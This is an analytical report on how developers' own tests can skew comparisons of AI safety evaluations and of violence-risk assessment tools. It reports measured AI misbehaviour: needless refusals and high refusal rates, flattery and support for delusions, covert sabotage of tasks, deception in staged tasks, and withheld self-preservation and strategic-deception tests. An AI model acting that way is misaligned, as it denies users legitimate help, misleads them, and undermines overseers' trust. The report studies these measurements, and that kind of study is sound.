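| Anthropic | Needless refusals | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Flattery and support for delusions | o3 did best, and the worst cases were most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders unasked | Opus 4 did this most often, by a modest margin |
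| Anthropic | Sabotaging a task without being noticed | Claude models succeeded more often |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Keeping to the system's rules when a user pushes back | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst |
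| OpenAI | Tutoring without giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did well, and Sonnet 4 was far ahead of Opus 4 with reasoning |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions from memory | Claude models made fewer errors but refused up to 70% of questions |
| OpenAI | Deception in staged tasks | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

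Neither suite clearly favoured its maker's models. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues rated o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models. Later in the report, they listed o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures, so the good result seems to apply mainly to o3. On OpenAI's suite, the Claude models led in one test and shared the lead in others.

This is reassuring, but some features of the tests helped the maker's models and others hurt them. Anthropic tested the models in a text format it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. In the jailbreak test, OpenAI's automated grader made errors on every model, but more often on the Claude models, because it marked tactful redirections as compliance. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the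 gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. Such errors can arise unintentionally when a grader suits one company's style of refusal.

A company's tests can also be harder on its own models, because companies build tests to find their own models' faults. To test whether models keep to the system's rules, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that its testers had found by looking for ones that defeated particular OpenAI models. OpenAI expected Claude to do well for this reason. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 possible prompts, and the failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that the first model fails, the first model will fail all of them and the second will fail about 10. The effect is smaller in practice because real models share many weaknesses.

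Unfamiliar tools can also make a rival's model look safer. In the sabotage test, a model that struggles with its tools is less likely to complete the harmful task. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference between the two companies' models to this kind of difficulty.

Even a clear pattern in these results could not have established that companies' suites favour their own models. If the two suites had ranked different companies' models higher, either both would have favoured their own makers' models or both would have favoured the rival's, and chance alone would produce the first outcome half the time. Testing more models or using more prompts would make the scores more precise, but there would still be only two companies to compare. The suites also test different things. Claude could do better on Anthropic's tests because Anthropic trains its models to avoid the behaviours it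 tests for, which would be a real strength.

The companies also chose which of their tests to run. Anthropic then withheld its scores for strategic deception and self-preservation, because its agent often failed to set up the scenarios properly and the judge lost track of what the models had done. Those are good reasons to leave out the scores, and Anthropic disclosed them, but readers can't tell which models did better on those tests.

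### The launch ranking of Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for running similar audits. One model plays the user and another judges the conversation. Anthropic published a ranking of 14 models with the tool, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Sonnet 4.5 may simply have been the safest model on these tests. But Anthropic had been auditing its own models with a similar agent since Claude 4, which gave it more opportunity than its rivals to find and fix the faults such an agent tests for. Fixing them is a real improvement, though the model may have improved less on behaviour the tool doesn't test.

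The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version of Petri to test Sonnet 4.5. This shows that outsiders can use the tool, but not that they would get the same ranking. To check the ranking, they would need to test models from several companies, preferably with their own opening scenarios and another company's model as the judge.

### Judges that share a maker with the model

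The choice of judge matters because a language model may favour answers from its own company's models. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models set each other problems in mathematics and programming and marked one another's answers, but not their own. In programming, OpenAI's three models gave an average of 79.94 points out of 100 to answers from OpenAI models and 70.94 to the rest. For DeepSeek's two models, the difference was 0.85 points.

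As Guo and colleagues note, OpenAI's models may have earned some of those 9 points by giving better answers. Researchers could check this by looking at how other companies' models marked the same answers. If those models also put OpenAI's answers 6 points ahead, for example, only the remaining 3 points would suggest favouritism. The experiment had few models per company and did not cover safety. Judges might have more room for favouritism in safety evaluations, because whether a response is harmful is often less clear-cut than whether a program works.

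Bowman and colleagues did not tell their Claude judge which model it was scoring, although a few models named themselves in conversation. The judge gave o3 better scores than the Claude models on several measures, so any remaining preference for a familiar style was too weak to put Claude first on those. Anthropic could estimate the size of that preference by having other companies' models score the same conversations, which would take much less work than repeating the exercise.

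### Choosing the test and the measure

A company can also get a better result by choosing which test to report. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models with three common ways of measuring social bias. The first used multiple-choice questions designed to expose stereotypes. The second used a language model to judge answers to provocative questions. The third measured how the tone of a response changed when the prompt mentioned a different nationality or gender.

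All three tests used the same list of nationalities, but the rankings differed. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B came last on the multiple-choice questions, second with the judge and third on tone. For gender bias, Flan-T5 XL came first with the judge and last on tone.

Some of these differences came from debatable scoring decisions. One multiple-choice question describes a British guest who was rude at an event and asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question was not answerable, and the test counted this as wrong. In another test, a judge rated answers from 0 to 10, and anything below 6 counted as biased. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan replied "They are competitive" and got a 7. Llama gave a longer, more careful answer and got a 5, which would have passed if the cutoff had been one point lower.

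Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye, without calculating a measure of agreement, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five ranked models, and IBM, where they worked, made another. Still, the results show how much room there is to choose which ranking to report. If five models were equally good and the three tests ranked them independently, each model would have a 49% chance of coming first at least once. With separate nationality and gender rankings for each test, six in all, the chance would be 74%. Real rankings tend to agree with one another, so the true chances are lower.

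The choice of measure can affect a comparison as much as the choice of test. In OpenAI's test of short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models, but the Claude models refused far more often. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first model's developer could accurately advertise 70% fewer errors, and the second's could accurately advertise more than three times as many correct answers. A reader needs the number of right, wrong and refused answers to compare the models.

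Companies have many safety tests to choose from. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, with 15 more datasets appearing in the first two months of 2024. The paper reviews about 100 publications criticising AI benchmarks and finds repeated complaints about commercial pressure, gaming and failure to separate real differences from noise. Because the review looked specifically for criticism, it can't show how common these problems are. Reliable benchmarks matter more now that the EU's AI Act gives them a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

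### Where comparison scores come from

A company comparing its model with others can run every model itself or copy its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download.

| What the report contained | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The developers reran the comparison models under one setup | 8 |
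| The developers copied some or all comparison scores | 22 |
| The report included any evaluation by a third party | 8 |

Scores copied from other reports are hard to interpret because the original testers may have used different prompts or settings. Copying could also make a company's new model look worse, since a rival's own report probably gives that rival's best score. Rerunning every model removes the difference in setup, but the company still chooses the settings and may know how to get better results from its own model.

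These were general technical reports, and safety reports may differ. Two language models coded them and a third settled disagreements, while a program checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the report. No person had checked the coding. The two coders agreed fairly well on the items in the table, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Türkoğlu also left out models whose documentation linked to no paper, and those may have even less outside testing.

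### Testing versions in private

A company can test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The best-documented case is on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, so it measures preferences rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could test many versions there without publishing the results, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

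LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that it had tried to honour every company's testing requests, and that a company choosing to submit more versions was not unfair to others. It also criticised a simulation in the paper for treating the versions as equally good. Real versions differ, so the one with the highest score may well be the best.

That objection is reasonable, but the winning version's score will still tend to be too high unless the published score uses only new votes on the released version. The same is true of the best result from several versions of a data-analysis method. For a safety suite, the equivalent of using new votes is testing the released model on new prompts.

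### Results that stay inside companies

Bowman and colleagues write that companies do a significant share of alignment evaluation work internally, then publish it late or not at all. People who build public suites often don't know how their suites are used. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One had put his benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone was using it.

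The interviewees who worked in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for important decisions about their companies' systems. They used internal tests, records of real use and user feedback, and kept adapting them. Companies may therefore be publishing results from the tests that matter less to them and keeping private the results that inform their decisions to release models. One interviewee suspected that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of PR campaigns.

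The main difficulty interviewees described in validating benchmarks was getting people to agree on the labels. One described a mental-health benchmark that needed repeated training sessions, group discussions and rounds of labelling because even psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm. Another saw some disagreement as legitimate, since stereotypes differ between countries, and wanted benchmarks to include the range of views. Agreement between raters shows that they apply a label consistently, but not that a model with a good score causes less harm in use. Testing that would be like checking whether a risk instrument predicts later offending.

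Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He argued that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, because companies then train their models on it, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The others had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, mostly because they lacked time or money or saw no sign that people were using their work. Models can therefore keep scoring well on an old suite after it has stopped being a useful test.

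Li and colleagues recruited these five people through their own contacts and social media, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are. But the interviews suggest that wanting a suite to be adopted isn't always enough to make its builders keep it up to date.

### Why funnel plots rarely help

Researchers can try to detect unpublished studies of medical tests with a funnel plot, but this method usually fails for safety suites because published scores often lack standard errors. Readers can't always calculate them from the number of prompts. OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 questions in about 20 variations each, or roughly 1,200 prompts. If a model failed 10% of them and every prompt were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If all the variations of a question always gave the same result, there would be only 60 independent observations, and the standard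 error would be 3.9 points. The actual standard error is between these two values, and calculating it requires the results for each question.

Even with correct standard errors, the plot would show little about selective publication. Everyone who runs the same suite uses the same number of prompts, so there are no small and large studies to compare. The standard errors would still vary a little because they depend on the failure rate. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error is 1.3 points for a model that fails 20% of the time and 0.4 points for one that fails 2% of the time. Safer models would therefore appear in the more precise part of the plot even if nobody had withheld results.

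Funnel tests also assume that studies make independent errors. If a suite's prompts happen to suit one company's models, every study that uses the suite will have the same error. Researchers have used registries to search for missing results on medical tests, but no list exists of the safety evaluations that companies have attempted, and a company can run a suite in a day and delete the result.

### What outsiders could check

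An outsider can find tests that a company has stopped reporting by comparing the reports it publishes with successive models. The company may have a good reason for dropping a test, such as every model reaching a perfect score, but it should be able to give that reason. If the suite is public and the model is available, the outsider can also run the missing test. Comparing reports only works for tests that the company has reported at least once.

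Companies could make unreported results easier to find by listing every safety test they run on a model before release, including those they stop early, and stating which version of the model they used. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could check that the list is complete. The company could keep dangerous details private and still publish the name of each test and whether it has released the result.

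Repeating the 2025 exercise with more companies would better test whether suites favour their makers' models. If four companies each ran their own suite on models from all four, there would be 24 ways to match the suites one-to-one with the companies. The matching of suites to their actual makers would produce the most generous results by chance only about 4% of the time. With three companies, there are six possible matches, so even the clearest result would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

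Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of safety testing because they take so much organising. They think publishing the test materials for others to run is easier, but this also lets companies train on the prompts. An outside body could instead publish its method and a few examples, keep the remaining prompts secret, and replace them regularly.

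## Ranking tools when the evidence is skewed

People who need a tool now usually have to choose using existing studies. Tests of several tools on the same sample give the least distorted evidence, so starting with them makes a ranking more defensible. If there are too few of those tests, people can rank the tools on independent studies alone. If independent studies are also scarce, they can include the developers' studies and subtract an estimated developer effect. Finally, they can check whether the ranking changes under other reasonable assumptions.

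### Tests on the same people

A tool's accuracy can vary a lot between samples. Ogonah and colleagues pooled four studies of how well the VRAG predicts violent reoffending, in which its AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. That range is about twice the gap between the first and last of the four tools they ranked. Scoring every tool on the same people prevents differences between samples from affecting the ranking, but the testers should still have no stake in which tool wins.

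Two of the pooled studies, both from Sweden, each scored their participants on both the VRAG and the H10 (the ten historical items of the HCR-20). Among 404 people, the AUC was 0.71 for the H10 and 0.68 for the VRAG. Among 106 people, it was 0.76 for the H10 and 0.68 for the VRAG.

Both tools were tested on the same cases, so part of the chance error cancels out in the comparison. The H10's average lead of about 0.04 falls just short of significance at the 5% level if the tools' errors correlate at 0.5, and is clearly significant if they correlate at 0.8, but the article doesn't give the correlation. The two Swedish studies also share an author, and their samples may include some of the same people, which would make the evidence weaker than two separate tests.

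A comparison in a British study from the same review falls short of this standard. The VRAG had an AUC of 0.74 and the full HCR-20 had 0.68, but the VRAG result covers 320 people and the HCR-20 result covers 671. The VRAG may have done better only because of who was left out of its sample.

### Removing a developer effect

Suppose tool A has a pooled diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 5.0, with 75% of the weight coming from its developers' studies. Those studies found an average DOR of 5.8, while independent studies of A found 3.2. Tool B has a pooled DOR of 3.5, and all its studies are independent. No study tested both tools. The pooled log DOR for each tool has a standard error of 0.15.

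On independent studies alone, A falls just below B. But those studies carry only a quarter of the total weight of A's studies, so the 95% confidence interval for A's DOR is wide, from 1.8 to 5.8, compared with 2.6 to 4.7 for B.

To use all of A's studies, the analyst can borrow an estimate of the developer effect from other tools:

adjusted log DOR = pooled log DOR − (developers' share of the weight × developer effect)

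In Singh and colleagues' data on nine violence-risk instruments, the developer effect was 0.70 on the log scale, or 0.39 when translators counted as developers. With an effect of 0.70, A's adjusted log DOR is 1.61 − 0.75 × 0.70 = 1.08, a DOR of about 2.96, which ranks A below B. With an effect of 0.39, A's DOR is about 3.7, which ranks it above B.

The order changes when the developer effect reaches 0.48, which is the difference between the two tools' log DORs (0.36) divided by 0.75. A therefore ranks first only if its developers' DORs are less than about 1.6 times what independent researchers would have found.

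The analyst must also use the same definition of developer for the effect and for the share of the weight. The 0.39 estimate includes translators as developers, so the 75% should include their studies too. If translators' studies carried another 15% of A's weight, the share would be 90%, and A's DOR would drop to 3.5, the same as B's.

| Assumption | DOR of A | DOR of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
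| No adjustment | 5.0 | 3.5 | A |
| Independent studies only | 3.2 | 3.5 | B |
| Developer effect of 0.70 | 2.96 | 3.5 | B |
| Developer effect of 0.39 | 3.7 | 3.5 | A |
| Developer effect of 0.39, with translators adding 15% of the weight | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equal |

None of the adjusted differences is large compared with its uncertainty. The estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of at least 0.19. Combining this with the standard errors of the two pooled results gives a 95% interval for A's DOR from half of B's to 1.4 times B's.

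B's figure may also be too high, because independent researchers can leave poor results unpublished. If unpublished studies with a DOR of 1 made up 13% of all the evidence on B, including them would lower its DOR to 2.96, equal to A's after the larger adjustment.

The defensible result here is a tie, so a buyer could choose on cost, staff time or the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Publishing only the row with the 0.70 adjustment would also give an overconfident ranking.

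### Why an average effect may not fit a particular tool

The 0.70 estimate comes from 12 developer samples across six instruments, with at most three per instrument, so we can learn little from it about how much the effect varies from tool to tool. For the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire discussed earlier, the gap between allegiant and independent studies was about 0.68 on the log scale with one scoring method and 1.45 with the other. Subtracting 1.45 from A's log DOR in the invented case would reduce its DOR to 1.7.

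Suppose an analyst knew that the developer effect averaged exactly 0.70 across tools, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about a third of tools would have an effect below 0.48. Even if the pooled DORs had no error, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that A should rank above B.

The effect may also depend on the cutoff. When Singh and colleagues counted "moderate" as low risk, the estimate was only 0.35, and chance could easily explain it. Subtracting that amount would leave A with a DOR of 3.8, still ahead of B. An adjustment should at least come from studies that used the same cutoff as the studies it corrects.

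How much of the developer effect to subtract also depends on its cause. If tool A did better in its developers' studies because their assessors followed the manual more closely, a buyer whose assessors can do the same should not subtract all of it.

The gap in A's own studies is more relevant than an average from other tools, but the estimate of 0.59 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 1.27. Ranking A on its independent studies alone amounts to subtracting this gap in full. An analyst can instead combine A's own gap with the average from other tools, giving A's gap more weight as its independent studies accumulate.

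### The 2011 ranking

*A comparative study of violence risk assessment tools* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2011) gave an early ranking of nine instruments, based on 68 studies with 88 samples and 25,980 people. The SAVRY, which assesses young people's risk of violence, had the highest predictive accuracy. The LSI-R, which predicts general offending in adults, and the PCL-R had the lowest.

The abstract names the highest- and lowest-ranked tools but gives no accuracy figures or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from it whether the differences exceed chance. It also mentions no test for missing studies. New data for 54 of the 88 samples came directly from other researchers, which probably made the comparison more complete but could also have biased it.

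The review probably didn't test for a developer effect either. When the same three researchers summarized earlier tests of that effect in 2013, they did not list their own review. But their 2013 dataset, which included the 2011 studies, shows that developers could have had little effect on this ranking. Only one of the SAVRY's 11 samples involved a developer, and none of the LSI-R's or PCL-R's did. If the samples had equal weight, a developer effect of 0.70 would have raised the SAVRY's pooled DOR by about 7%. An effect of 0.39 across that sample and the SAVRY's two translator samples would have raised it by about 11%. Correcting for either increase could change the order only if the SAVRY's lead was narrow.

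Differences between the people assessed are a bigger problem for this ranking. Accuracy was higher in older samples, so age is unlikely to explain why a tool for young people came first. But its lead is weak evidence of which tool suits a hospital for adults. Predicting violence in teenagers is also a different task from predicting any new offence by adults on probation.

Agreement with another review by the same team would add little support, because the two reviews probably share many of the same studies, along with any distortion in them. The other review, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), covered 73 samples from replication studies published between 1995 and 2011.

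### The 2023 ranking

Ogonah and colleagues avoided some of these problems by restricting their review to people discharged from forensic hospitals. For violent reoffending, they ranked the H10 first, the HCR-20 and the VRAG joint second, and the Static-99 last. Even the largest gap in AUC, 0.08 between the H10 and the Static-99, has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.20 if the two estimates are independent. They describe the four tools as performing similarly.

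The order of the top three is even less certain, because the result for the H10 appears to contain an error. The AUCs in its three studies were 0.61, 0.71 and 0.76. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.70, close to the 0.69 of both the HCR-20 and the VRAG. The published 0.72 matches the average of the two Swedish studies alone. The published I² of zero also doesn't fit the three results, which differ enough to give an I² of about 67%.

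The review dealt with affiliation by pooling only studies it classed as independent validations. But three of the nine HCR-20 studies have an author whose name matches one of the four people who wrote that version's manual. Those three studies average an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the other six, so a developer effect doesn't seem to have helped the HCR-20 here. Readers should still check what a review means by "independent".

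The article reports no test for missing studies, and none of the four tools had enough studies for a useful funnel-plot test. The researchers searched four databases without language limits, looked through the first 100 Google Scholar results and checked the reference lists of earlier reviews, but they would have missed any study that nobody wrote up.

The Static-99 was also at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to predict sexual reoffending. For that outcome, its pooled AUC across three studies was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.74). No other tool had enough suitable studies of sexual reoffending to be ranked against it.

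The ranking therefore doesn't show that one of these tools is best, but it does support a suggestion by Ogonah and colleagues. If the HCR-20's ten historical items predict violence about as well as the full tool, a service could save time by using only those items for prediction. The service would still need a way to plan treatment, and an AUC doesn't measure how useful a tool is for that.

### When there is almost no independent evidence

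These methods have too little evidence to work with when applied to tools for assessing the risk of violent extremism. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 validation studies of six tools. Their search ended in December 2021, but they checked some newer papers and found that these did not change the main conclusion.

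Thirteen of the 20 studies concerned the TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs for threat assessors. Its lead developer, J. Reid Meloy, co-wrote eight of those 13. Multi-Health Systems sells the tool, and according to the review, Meloy may receive royalties. The other five tools had at most two studies each, and another eight tools in the search had no eligible studies.

Four studies tested whether people who committed extremist violence had higher total scores on the TRAP-18 than others at risk of doing so. The pooled correlation was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.79), with an I² of 86%. The review gives correlations of about 0.38 to 0.48 for the Static-99R, the HCR-20 and the VRAG. On these figures alone, the TRAP-18 would rank above all three.

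Removing the developer's work would make the tool look even better. Meloy, the developer, co-wrote only one of the four studies, and it had the lowest correlation, 0.21. The three independent studies found 0.64, 0.65 and 0.82, and together they give 0.71. Subtracting an average developer effect would make little sense because the only developer result is the lowest.

The independent results have other serious weaknesses. In all four studies, the outcome was already known when researchers scored the tool, which could have influenced the scores. Three of the four studies also relied on publicly available information, such as news reports. Another team found that about half of the TRAP-18's items could not be scored from such sources.

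The highest correlation came from a study of 44 homeless people with severe mental illness. Only two had committed extremist violence, and both scored higher than everyone else, which gives an AUC of 1. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues lowered the AUC to 0.98 to include the study, then converted it to a correlation of 0.82. That conversion assumes that half the sample committed violence. When only two of 44 people did, the same AUC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. The pooled analysis also weights the study by its 44 participants, although almost everything the study can show depends on two of them.

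No study had assessed people first and then followed them to see who became violent. This matters especially because extremist reoffending is rare, at around 3% in the studies the review cites. Suppose a tool had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which would be unusually good. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 24 of the 30 who later reoffended and 194 of the 970 who did not. Almost nine in ten people flagged would be false positives.

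Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues declined to recommend any of these tools over another. This is better than ranking them by the number or results of their studies, since a tool with no published validation may be better or worse than the TRAP-18. They suggest practitioners can still use the tools as checklists of things to consider, but not as the only basis for an important security decision.

### Combining direct and indirect comparisons

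When many teams have compared different pairs of tools, an analyst can combine their results in a network meta-analysis. If one study compares tool A with tool C on the same people and another compares tool B with tool C, the difference between their results gives an indirect comparison of A with B. The analyst then averages the indirect result with any direct comparison, giving more weight to the more precise one. This assumes that the studies are similar enough for C to serve as a common reference.

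A bias-adjusted version also estimates the developer effect:

observed difference between A and B = true difference + β × *x* + error

Here *x* is 1 if A's developers ran the study, −1 if B's developers did, and 0 if the team was neutral. The analyst can use one β for all tools or let β vary by tool around an average.

Suppose A's developers find that A's log DOR is 0.60 higher than B's. Neutral researchers find that A's log DOR is 0.10 higher than C's in one study and that B's is 0.05 higher than C's in another. The indirect comparison therefore puts A only 0.05 above B, so the estimated developer effect is 0.55. If each of the three results has a standard error of 0.20, the standard error of that effect is 0.35. Its 95% interval is −0.13 to 1.23, so the effect could be due to chance. It could also reflect A really performing better in the kind of people its developers studied.

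This method therefore needs many studies that test two or more tools on the same people. A chain of comparisons must connect all the tools, and developers and neutral teams must have tested some of the same pairs. Otherwise the model cannot separate a better tool from a biased comparison. The studies should also use the same outcome and cutoffs. Because the tools' errors are related, each study should report how many reoffenders both tools flagged, how many each flagged alone and how many neither flagged, and give the same counts for people who did not reoffend.

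The evidence on violence-risk instruments falls well short of this. In the results that Ogonah and colleagues pooled for violent reoffending, no study included both the Static-99 and any of the other three tools. A network built from those results would not link the Static-99 to the other tools, and no statistical adjustment could create that link.

### What to ask a vendor

A vendor can often provide information that would improve a comparison but doesn't appear in the published papers. A buyer who has asked for a list of every validation study can follow up with these questions:

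- Which studies tested the tool and a rival on the same people, including any in which the rival did better?
- Which of the researchers helped write or translate the manual, sell training or receive royalties?
- How many true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives did each study find at the cutoff in the current manual?
- Of the people placed at each risk level, how many later offended?
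- How closely do ordinary staff agree when they score the same case?
- Can an independent analyst have the anonymized data?

Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported only the AUC, and one reported calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual offending rates. A tool can rank people well while overstating everybody's risk, so a good AUC is not enough if a hospital will use the probabilities to make decisions.

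Agreement between raters can be much lower among ordinary staff than among researchers. When two experienced researchers scored 50 cases with the ERG22+, an extremism tool used in prisons, their kappa was 0.93. When 33 trained practitioners scored two cases, kappa was only 0.47 for one case and 0.59 for the other. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer should not expect its own staff to agree as closely as the researchers did.

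The accuracy a tool needs depends on the decision it will inform. Ogonah and colleagues advise against using a tool to decide how long someone stays in hospital unless validations show high sensitivity. They want evidence of high specificity when a tool is used to plan discharge and allocate resources. Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80% and specificity from 55% to 85% in the studies that reported these figures for violent reoffending, so buyers should ask for the figures at the cutoff they plan to use.

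Buyers of automated graders for AI can compare two graders on the same sample themselves. They could have people label 400 responses from their own system, without seeing any grader's verdict, and then run both graders on all of them. The vendors should not see the responses beforehand. If exactly one of the two graders is wrong on 40 responses, one grader would need to be right on at least 27 of the 40 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

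A court needs to know whether the evidence supports an expert's particular claim. According to Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues, the criteria US courts use under the Frye and Daubert standards are empirical testing, a known error rate, peer-reviewed publication and general acceptance among scientists. They think the TRAP-18 may not meet the first two. A lawyer can ask what the tool's false positive rate is among people similar to the defendant, and whether the expert earns money from the tool or a rival.

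A regulator can require answers that a single buyer might not get. It could approve a tool only after an independent study in the population where the vendor wants to sell it, with the cutoff registered before anyone sees the outcomes. It could also require the vendor to publish the result even if the tool does badly. Singh and colleagues recommend considering developers' interests when choosing members of expert panels and guideline groups, so a regulator should apply the same disclosure rules to its own advisers.
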